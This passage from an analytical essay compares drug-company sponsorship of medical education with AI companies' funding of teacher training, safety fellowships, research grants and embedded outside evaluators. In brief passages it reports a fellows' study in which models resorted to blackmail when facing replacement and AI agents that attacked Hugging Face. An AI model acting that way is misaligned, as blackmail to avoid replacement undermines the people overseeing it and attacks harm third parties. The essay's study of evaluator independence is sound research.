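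Recusal fails here because the grants pay everyone's salary. Loewenstein and colleagues describe the same problem in finance, where companies could hire and fire the agencies that rated their bonds. Limiting the share of a provider's income that comes from any one company would reduce the pressure to please that company. Paying providers from a separate fund would reduce it further, though they would then have to please whoever runs the fund.

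#### Future work

ACCME's rules cover only current and recent company ties, so a cardiologist who has none but hopes to gain some has nothing to disclose. The Irish doctors described companies hiring specialists to give "masterclasses", and a well-received talk at an accredited course is a good way to attract such an offer.

None of the three remedies in the table does much about a speaker's hope of future work with a company. A provider can't ask people to step aside because of a job they haven't been offered, and a speaker could want consulting work even if companies had never paid for courses. A ban on speakers working for affected companies for a year or two after the talk would address this, but it would be hard to enforce, and some experts would probably refuse to teach.

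#### Income outside the disclosed category

Every disclosure rule has to define what must be disclosed. A society that names the company behind a course grant, for example, does not have to mention the same company's booth fees. Cain also found that when people must disclose a conflict, some will avoid meeting the technical conditions that trigger the rule, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

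Authors also omit conflicts they should disclose. *Conflict of interest reporting by authors* examined 39 people whom whistleblowers had linked to the promotion of drugs for unapproved uses. Of the 404 articles they had published related to those drugs, only 62 (15%) contained an adequate disclosure. Better forms can help. *The effect of a conflict of interest disclosure form using closed questions* found that declared conflicts rose steeply at the German medical journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt* after it began asking authors specific yes-or-no questions, but not at two comparison journals that kept their old policies.

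A wider definition of commercial support reveals more income, but the audience must still judge how much that income matters. A ban on commercial support would miss booth fees unless it covered all payments from the company, whatever they are called.

#### Friendship and gratitude

Some of the Irish doctors felt obliged to talk to sales representatives at conference stands because, as one put it, "they've sponsored the meeting and it wouldn't happen if they weren't there". Another felt pressure to move patients to a company's drug after the company had paid for their hotel and conference fee. Naming the sponsor does not remove that sense of obligation, and may remind attendees of it.

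A ban on gifts and travel would remove some reasons for gratitude, and separate funding would make it less clear which company to thank. Neither would end a friendship between a course director and a former colleague who now works for the sponsor. The director could step aside from decisions about that company, but only if someone knew about the friendship. Few providers would want to investigate their staff's friends, so many personal ties have no practical remedy.

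### Are financial conflicts different from other interests?

Doctors have reasons other than money to be biased. A cardiologist who spent 20 years testing a blood thinner may overrate it without taking money from its maker. Careers, reputations and loyalty to a theory can distort a lecture, and a provider that excluded everyone with strong views would be left with speakers who knew little about the subject. This argument implies that rules about money address only one source of bias and may drive away good teachers.

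A doctor can be entirely honest and still prescribe a drug too often, as the oncologists who used denosumab against guidelines after a company payment may have done. In Relias Media's *New disclosure requirements could have some unintended consequences*, Thomas Stossel, a Harvard professor of medicine, blamed the "obsession" with financial conflicts on people who make a career of hunting for corruption and almost never find doctors committing harmful acts. That standard is too strict because it would miss overprescribing by honest doctors.

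Torgerson and colleagues accept that intellectual interests can distort medicine, but give priority to financial interests because these create bias in one direction. If ten experts lectured on preventing strokes over a year, some would favour drugs and others surgery or diet, and a doctor who heard them all would notice that they disagreed. Company money would strengthen only the side with something to sell. Rival companies do push doctors towards different drugs, as the sponsors of Procardia and Cardizem did, but both want doctors to prescribe a brand.

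This is a difference of degree, because intellectual interests do not always cancel out. Surgeons as a group may overrate surgery, and students of the same influential teacher may share a mistake. A provider can invite someone from another specialty to argue the other side, but that is harder when only one side has the money to train and promote its speakers.

The better reply is that the cardiologist can remove a financial interest by ending a consulting contract, but can't discard 20 years of opinions. Financial interests and opinions often occur together, but removing the money would at least stop a company from deciding whose sincere opinion reaches the largest audience.

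Removing financial interests also has drawbacks. Torgerson and colleagues want to end all industry funding of CME, but Larkin and colleagues point out that restrictions would require other sources of money for doctors' education. When no independent expert is available for a clinical guideline, Torgerson and colleagues would let people with conflicts contribute their knowledge but not vote on the recommendations. Similarly, a course could have the cardiologist explain how the blood thinner works and someone without company ties say when doctors should prescribe it.

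## What do AI companies fund in safety training and research, and what could it shape?

AI companies pay for training for schoolteachers, fellowships for new safety researchers, and grants to outside scientists. The company fellowships give the sponsor the most influence, because its staff propose or supervise the projects and it may later hire the fellows. In medicine, company-funded research favours the sponsor more often than other research does. Testing for the same pattern is harder in AI safety, because many of the projects are meant to find faults in models and the field has no agreed outcome comparable to prescriptions in medicine.

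### A sponsored academy for teachers

The closest match to sponsored CME is a programme for schoolteachers, although it teaches how to use AI more than AI safety. In July 2025 Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged $23 million over five years to the National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, which they launched with a teachers' union, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT). *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025) reported that the training would be free and carry continuing education credit.

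The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers, about one in ten US teachers. If it succeeds, the companies will have paid $57.50 per teacher, a small sum for introducing a teacher, and perhaps a whole school, to their products. OpenAI pledged $10 million of the total, of which $8 million is cash and $2 million is engineering support, computing access and technical guidance.

*Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses* (Sparks, 2026) describes a March 2026 session where about 50 teachers learned to build AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. Teachers train other teachers in these sessions, with limited support from AI companies. ACCME's rules would not allow a drug company even that limited role in a course about its products.

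The union's president, Randi Weingarten, wants the academy to be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor", according to Share My Lesson's *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation’s Classrooms?*, an article on the union's site. But instructors in a session on building agents can treat every company's product fairly and still assume that teachers should build them. All three sponsors gain when teachers use more AI. Sparks reports experts' concern that teachers who have an agent write their letters to parents may be less likely to remember important details about students. An observer could check whether the sessions spend as much time on problems like this as on the hours an agent saves.

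The union has still made demands on its sponsors while taking their money. In September 2026 AFT (2026) announced a privacy and safety standard for schools that it had agreed with Microsoft after "months of intense negotiations". In November AFT (2026) announced a legally binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency. These agreements are some evidence of the union's independence, but they may also make it easier for the two companies to sell to schools. They provide little evidence about whether the lessons are balanced.

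### Fellowships for new safety researchers

Anthropic began its fellowship in 2025 as a six-month pilot to support 10 to 15 people without officially employing them. By late 2026, more than 200 people had taken part, and the programme ran for four months. Anthropic wants the projects to fit its overall research priorities. Its researchers pitch ideas to the fellows, who choose one and shape it with their mentor.

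OpenAI started a similar pilot in September 2026. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) listed priority areas such as safety evaluation, severe misuse and the oversight of AI agents. Fellows work closely with OpenAI mentors and must produce a substantial output, such as a paper or dataset. OpenAI did not state in the announcement whether it can review or delay what fellows publish.

Company staff also teach in programmes their employers do not run. MATS, a nonprofit that trains safety researchers, lists mentors for its autumn 2026 fellowship from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and from independent groups such as Redwood Research.

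| | Anthropic Fellows | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | MATS, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | Nearly 5 months | 10 weeks |
| Living costs | $3,850 a week | Monthly stipend | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Compute support and credits for OpenAI's models | $8,000 a month |
| Mentors | Anthropic staff | OpenAI staff | Staff of several companies and independent groups |

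The table lists the Anthropic stipend for fellows who started in May and July 2026. It totals about $67,000 over four months, and the computing budget adds $60,000, so nearly half of the direct support is for computing.

Each kind of support could influence a fellow differently. A stipend covers living expenses, and a fellow could do the same work on a stipend from anyone else. Compute credits for one company's models, though, encourage research on those models. A mentor probably matters more than either. Many fellows are new to the field, and the mentor teaches them which questions are worth asking and what a convincing answer looks like. A mentor can sincerely pass on an employer's assumptions, as a cardiologist who has worked with one company for years might.

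The results so far do not seem to promote the sponsors' products. In one project, Anthropic fellows tested 16 models from several companies in simulated workplaces, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from across the industry resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. A drug company would hardly welcome an equivalent finding about its own drug. But a flaw shared by every company's models puts none of them at a disadvantage, and the finding supports Anthropic's long-standing view that AI is dangerous and needs more safety research. It is therefore hard to tell which way a sponsor's bias would push this kind of work.

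Other projects help the sponsor directly. One fellow developed a way to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) using only a handful of examples. Anthropic made the method a key part of its own models' protections. The public may benefit too, but the company had an obvious reason to prefer the topic.

The timing of OpenAI's fellowship also drew suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) reports that the company posted the fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* described how OpenAI had dissolved two of its internal safety teams. This is weak evidence that the fellowship was a response to the article, since OpenAI must have needed weeks or months to arrange mentors and office space. Whatever the motive, the fellows can't replace those teams, because they have no access to OpenAI's internal systems.

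### Who hires the fellows?

More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work full-time at Anthropic. If that share holds for all 200 fellows, that is about 70 people. On an earlier job page, Anthropic said that over 40% had received a full-time offer. It also asked for people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", so the company was partly using the fellowship to recruit.

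A fellow may hope to be hired by the company that funds the fellowship, and sponsored CME has no real equivalent. A doctor at a course on preventing strokes already has a job, and the maker of the blood thinner isn't looking to hire the people attending. The fellow is more like a speaker who hopes for consulting work from the sponsor, except that a whole career is at stake. A fellow who wants an offer has reason to choose the project the mentor likes best, and to hesitate before publishing a paper that embarrasses the company. Nobody at Anthropic would need to ask for this, and disclosing the stipend in the paper would not reveal it.

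Recruiting people who already want to work at Anthropic also creates the same selection problem as in the prescribing studies, because former fellows may have thought well of the company before they applied.

Hiring by AI companies also affects who is left to work outside them. Evaluators, universities and governments all want to recruit from the small group of people who can do this research, and a company that has supervised someone for four months has an advantage in hiring them. However, Anthropic accepts people from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity who may have no experience in AI, and it says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere. If most fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field, the fellowship increases the number of independent researchers, even after Anthropic has hired a third of the fellows. The fellowship mainly affects where fellows work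 if most would have entered the field anyway.

MATS ties its fellows less closely to a single employer, because they can learn from people at rival companies and from people who have chosen not to work for any of them. But if the best-known mentors come from the companies, fellows may still conclude that the best research happens there.

### Grants to outside researchers

A company has less control when it gives money to a fund that others run. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) for The Alignment Project, a fund that the UK government's AI Security Institute set up. That is about a fifth of the fund's total of more than £27 million. OpenAI states that its money does not influence which projects are selected and only lets the fund support more of the proposals that experts had already vetted. If so, OpenAI could not choose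 topics or recipients in that round.

The fund's other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, several governments and several philanthropies. The UK AI Security Institute says a group of expert advisers will guide the fund's direction. One of them, Zico Kolter, is a Carnegie Mellon University professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a nonprofit developing an AI system meant to be safe by design. LawZero is among the 60 projects that won funding. Advisers on direction don't necessarily vote on grants, so neither case shows favouritism. The field is also small, and a fund that excluded every expert with a tie to a company or an applicant would have trouble finding advisers.

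The AI Safety Fund is older and smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic partners set it up in 2023 with just over $10 million. The independent Meridian Institute ran it until the institute began to close in 2025, and the companies' own industry association then took over. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients from December 2025, which were chosen from over 100 proposals and shared more than $5 million. The fund has paid for work that could embarrass its sponsors. Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes one example, a test by the nonprofit SecureBio of whether AI models could help malicious people do dangerous virology.

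When a company gives grants itself, it usually says which subjects it has in mind:

- Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service, to people studying the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download. The company had just released two such models. It suggested topics, including how to make models safer to release openly, but also invited other ideas.
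- OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects to test, challenge and build on policy proposals that OpenAI had published in April.
- In November 2026 OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network on AI and children. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*, the research teams keep control of their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings.

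The policy grants show how a sponsor can set the research agenda even when it welcomes criticism. A researcher who takes the money may conclude that an OpenAI proposal is bad, but will still have spent a year on it rather than on a proposal that OpenAI did not think of or did not like. The Irish doctor who described a company's evening on vitamin D noticed the same effect.

The terms for the research on children are the strongest of the three, and OpenAI has a lot at stake in the findings. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the company faced several lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven people to suicide. A promise that researchers can publish unfavorable findings removes one of the main ways a sponsor can distort research, but it doesn't determine which harms they study or whether OpenAI gives them the conversation records they would need.

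Much larger grants than these are coming. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. The foundation chose four areas to begin with: biological threats, cyberattacks, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Because so much money comes from one source, the choice of areas may matter more than the terms of any single grant. Researchers in those areas will find it easier to hire students, who will be applying for grants of their own in a few years.

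### What medicine knows about sponsored research

Medicine has better evidence on sponsored research than on sponsored teaching. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Lundh and colleagues compared company-funded drug and device studies with studies that had no company funding. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). At that second ratio, if 60 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 80 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

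The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers from knowing who received which treatment). Lundh and colleagues therefore suspected causes that the checks do not detect. For example, a company might compare its new drug with too low a dose of an old one, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished.

Some of the difference may be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they expect to work. But that doesn't explain as well why the conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to agree with the studies' own results (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98).

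These ratios do not carry over directly to AI safety, because drug trials test whether the sponsor's product works, while fellows often study how a model fails. The lesson about method probably does carry over. A reader who checks only whether a paper's experiments were sound will miss a sponsor's influence on which experiments the researchers ran.

Research on social media companies is a closer comparison. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2026) found that about half of the social media studies they examined in leading scientific journals had ties to the industry through earlier funding, collaboration or employment. Most of these papers did not disclose the ties. Studies with ties also tended to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features. We would expect this association if industry ties influence which questions researchers ask, but it could also arise because researchers who study other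 subjects are more willing to work with companies.

### What OpenAI paid for in FrontierMath

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing models. It is the kind of AI research most like a drug trial, because a company can advertise a good score. The best-known dispute over a sponsored benchmark, in 2024 and 2025, was about FrontierMath. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, announced the benchmark in November 2024. It contained several hundred very hard mathematics problems written by professional mathematicians. Epoch kept the problems secret so that models could not learn the answers in training.

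OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Its role became public only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved under 2%. Epoch's contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around then.

Some of the mathematicians found out even later, during a public argument in January 2025. Epoch had told only some contributors that an AI company was paying, and had not said which one. Epoch also revealed that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

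None of this shows that OpenAI broke the promise. Epoch tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, but OpenAI had used a different version with more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Still, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had kept the promise, and they had to trust its score on a test whose answers it had been able to read.

Epoch admitted that it should have been more open. It published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see, and promised to tell future contributors about funding and access from the start. It also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This last change did the most to solve the problem, because it let Epoch check whether a model did suspiciously better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Earlier disclosure would have let the mathematicians refuse to contribute, and some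 might have, but readers still could not have corrected the score.

### What could play the part of prescriptions?

Prescriptions are a convenient measure because pharmacies and insurers already record them, they directly affect the sponsor's income, and researchers can compare them before and after a course. For its fellowship, Anthropic instead reports that over 65% of fellows have published work, which is a measure of productivity. Even a 100% publication rate would not show whether the fellowship had steered papers away from awkward subjects.

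For the teachers' academy, a good substitute would be data on which AI products teachers use, and how much. One teacher at the March session had recently switched from ChatGPT to Anthropic's Claude over data privacy, which had nothing to do with the training. When a session has more applicants than places, the academy could assign the places by lot, then compare the teachers who got in with those who didn't a few months later. A shift towards one sponsor's product would resemble what happened with Procardia and Cardizem. A rise in the use of all AI products would be harder to judge, because better teaching might also cause it.

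Researchers do not buy a product, so any sponsor influence would have to be measured in their work, for example in how they rate the sponsor's models. Readers who don't know who funded the papers could score how serious each paper makes the faults of each company's models sound. If Anthropic-funded researchers consistently made Claude's faults sound less serious than other researchers did, that would be much like Bowman's finding that speakers praised the sponsor's drug.

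A study of careers would take longer. Researchers could compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place, since the two groups would have similar abilities and interest in working for the company. Suppose that 30% of those who missed out later published criticism of Anthropic's safety practices. With 200 people in each group, a study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the share among fellows were below about 18% or above about 44%, but it could miss smaller differences. It would also have to separate the effect of the fellowship from that of the job that often follows it, because employees of any company are less free to criticise it.

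Even a clear difference would not show who was right. Mitchell and colleagues could call some denosumab prescribing bad because guidelines advised against it, but AI safety has few guidelines that everyone accepts. A former fellow who has stopped criticising Anthropic may be keeping quiet in the hope of a job, or may have been persuaded by what they saw. The best check may be to wait and see whether attackers defeat the safeguards that papers report as working. If this happens more often with sponsored papers than with independent ones, sponsorship probably made the researchers too optimistic.

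### What would be lost without company money?

The companies employ many of the people who know most about advanced models, and some research needs those models and a great deal of computing power. OpenAI gives these reasons for its internal work. It also concedes that the companies have no advantage on many useful questions, and that the field needs independent teams whose ideas may not fit any company's plans.

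The argument from access is weaker for the fellowships than it first appears, because OpenAI's fellows get no internal access and Anthropic's mainly use open models and services that anyone can buy. A foundation or a government could pay for the same computing power, but it could not easily buy the mentor's time. For a beginner, four months of close supervision by an experienced researcher may be worth more than the stipend.

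Companies also pay for work that might otherwise not happen. The AI Safety Fund accepted only about one proposal in ten in its latest round, so good researchers are probably already going without money. Governments and charities support the field too, including through The Alignment Project, but that fund would have been about a fifth smaller without OpenAI. Teachers are in a similar position. Weingarten says there is "a real demand from educators" for training in AI. A union that turned down the $23 million would have had to find the money elsewhere or leave the teaching to the companies' own courses, such as those in Microsoft's $4 billion programme for schools and nonprofits.

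## Who pays the outside evaluators of AI models, and on what terms?

Foundations, governments, individual donors and sometimes AI companies fund the outside evaluators of AI models. Some evaluators refuse any payment from the companies they evaluate. But they still need a developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and the developer often supplies the computing power and has some say over what the evaluator publishes. These terms may influence an evaluator more than a fee would, because a foundation can replace a company's money but can't provide access to the company's unreleased models.

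### How much testing do outsiders do?

AI companies run most of the tests they report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, the companies ran 68% themselves. Outside organisations ran the other 166 or so, just over two per system card.

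The same few outside evaluators appear in several companies' model cards, and some receive money from companies they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than would be expected by chance. Even when no AI company funds them, evaluators that rely on the same foundation may share its assumptions about which dangers deserve attention.

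The study covers only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it could miss private tests and unannounced payments. Counting evaluations has the same weakness as counting CME activities, because a test that takes an afternoon counts as much as one that takes three months.

### Donations, free tokens and fees

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, has one of the strictest funding policies. It has never accepted money from AI companies and does not take donations that their employees make or direct. It relies on foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts and Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and wealthy individuals, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR can afford to turn company money down because donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according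 to its *Updates*.

METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens". Tokens are the short pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Free tokens for testing a model are easy to defend. Drug companies often supply the pills for trials of their drugs, and an evaluator that paid for its tokens would be giving money to the company it was evaluating. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it from having to raise that money elsewhere. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an organisation that refuses cash but takes tokens worth millions of dollars is not independent. METR publishes no dollar value for the tokens alongside its list of donors, so outsiders can't tell how large the subsidy is compared with its other income.

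Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, accepts gifts that METR would refuse. Under its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, it publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI companies and their employees. In 2025, Anthropic employees gave 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees gave 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. The companies gave nothing. The employees' 38% share is not far below the 44% of CME income that companies supply through grants, advertising and exhibits.

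Unlike a company's grant, an employee's gift isn't made on the company's behalf, and the donor may even want someone to examine the company more closely. But many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and Transluce would have lost nearly a third of its income if its donors at Anthropic had all stopped giving. In its published figure, Transluce counts donors as company employees only if they worked there when they gave, so it would leave out a gift from someone who had left the month before with a large shareholding.

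Transluce would accept a fee for an evaluation if both sides disclosed it, but had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better.

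A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may meet the financial requirement, since it is so large that one client's fees probably make little difference to it.

Besides the fee, Faculty is tied to Anthropic through Accenture. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help other companies adopt Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe, Accenture could lose some of that business. The education firms that worked for Parke-Davis had a similar conflict of interest.

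Two other evaluators have, or could have, financial interests beyond their evaluation work. Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, promotes a monitoring product called Watcher on the same website as its research. Findings that models misbehave could help it attract customers, which would bias its results towards alarm. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might one day want such an offer has an incentive like that of the cardiologist who hopes for consulting work, but the sum is far larger.

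### Foundations whose donors own AI shares

An evaluator can also receive money from investors in an AI company. Gyges describes one possible route. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from donors who are also investors in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges adds that METR more recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at RAND, a policy research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof.

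METR's own records confirm only part of this. Its updates show that it started inside the Alignment Research Center and became a separate nonprofit in December 2023. Coefficient Giving and RAND are not named on its public list of supporters, though the list also includes "many others".

The link is easier to document for Epoch AI, the organisation behind the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026. A list of grants does not show what shares the donors own, so a reader checking for a conflict would need another source.

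Suppose a donor has a fifth of their wealth in one AI company and funds an evaluator through a foundation. If the evaluator publishes a damaging report and the company's value falls by 5%, the donor loses 1% of their wealth. If the foundation then cut every grant in proportion, a $10 million grant would shrink by $100,000, which is a weak reason to soften a report.

The donor's choice of evaluator probably matters more. Parke-Davis funded pain specialists who already liked its drug, and a donor who believes Anthropic is the most responsible AI company may likewise prefer evaluators who agree. But a donor who fears AI may prefer evaluators who expect to find serious dangers, so we can't tell from the shareholding alone which kind a donor will fund.

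### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. OpenAI was under pressure because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's terms for METR changed during the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of a later METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing. The reviewers made small changes to the wording and methods after Anthropic's comments, but kept all their conclusions.

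Six METR evaluators working inside Anthropic can publish their conclusions without the company's consent, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic gave up its veto in October. The evaluators work in its offices on company equipment, and Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

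METR staff spent eleven weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In the resulting November report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's main estimate as about twice the earlier rate of improvement, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

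Anthropic could redact any non-public information from a companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This right was broad because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but must trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

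OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
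| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Close to an employee's | Selected models, training records and researchers | A handful of models, with selected tests and transcripts |
| Company's control over publication | Can require some redactions but has no veto | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions of non-public information, and bars results about internal-only models |
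| What the evaluator can reveal about these limits | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | What access OpenAI refused, and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication, under the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

#### Choosing what to examine

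The evaluators at OpenAI have some freedom to choose their questions within limits agreed with the company. METR's first assessment, for example, covers OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. An honest and thorough report could still leave out a more worrying subject, as a sponsored medical course can.

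Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will also publish what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this looked like contract work. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives the public less information than an assessment written for outsiders.

#### Talking to employees

Apollo Research can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts its evaluators, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report a danger in confidence might therefore stay silent. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish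 it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Von Arx also objected that none of the evaluators can read the Slack messages OpenAI employees send one another. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

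#### Reporting on unreleased models

Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could act on the findings, but the public would not see them in full.

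This is a serious gap, because some of the worst dangers may arise before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, and that tests of a finished model could not have caught it. A company might have good reasons to keep an unreleased model secret, such as protecting its methods from rivals, but a restriction that covers every result also hides findings that would not reveal those methods.

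### Why access can act as payment

OpenAI is not paying Transluce for the pilot. It will cover computing costs and provide devices, a workspace and, most valuably, access. Transluce's staff will read internal tests and the models' written reasoning, which few outsiders see. This should improve their research, and may help the organisation recruit staff, attract donors and influence OpenAI. A fee could bring some of those benefits, but foundation money could not buy the access.

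Suppose two equally good evaluators each spend three months inside an AI company, unpaid. One writes a harsh report, and the company does not invite it back. The other writes a milder report and returns the next year. By the third year, the second evaluator has gained far more from the relationship. It knows the company's systems much better and has published more, so a government looking for expert advice would probably choose it, and a donor might too.

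A CME provider that needs its next grant faces similar pressure, but it can usually look for another sponsor, whereas an evaluator can get access to Anthropic's unreleased models only from Anthropic. OpenAI approves the staff who take part in Transluce's work and decides whether Transluce gets any access beyond what the two have agreed. Transluce hopes to do a larger assessment in early 2027, but it will write its first report while that arrangement is still uncertain.

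An AI company can drop an evaluator, even one with broad access, or replace it with a more agreeable one. Gyges writes that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, and they work for a government that can punish it, while METR has no such protection or power.

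However, the companies also need the evaluators. Few organisations have METR's expertise and reputation, and Anthropic would look as though it had something to hide if it ended METR's access after a harsh report. Transluce has a similar protection because it can publish a list of the requests that OpenAI refused. It can also take a dispute to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee. These protections work best during an assessment, because a company that doesn't renew an agreement can give many plausible reasons, such as a lack of office space or a change of priorities.

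Repeatable tests would make evaluators less dependent on a single company's goodwill, because another team could check the results. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, considers such tests and the evaluators' expertise important alongside access. But another team could repeat a test of an internal model only if the company gave it access too.

### Have evaluators published unwelcome findings?

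Gyges's most serious objection is to the social ties between METR's staff and AI company employees. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties of this kind, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. METR replies that accurate and impartial assessments are its highest priority, and that it reduces conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest. Friendships with employees could still make a harsh report uncomfortable to write, even if METR accepted no free tokens from the companies.

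Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. This was enough to study one question in some depth, but not to watch the whole company.

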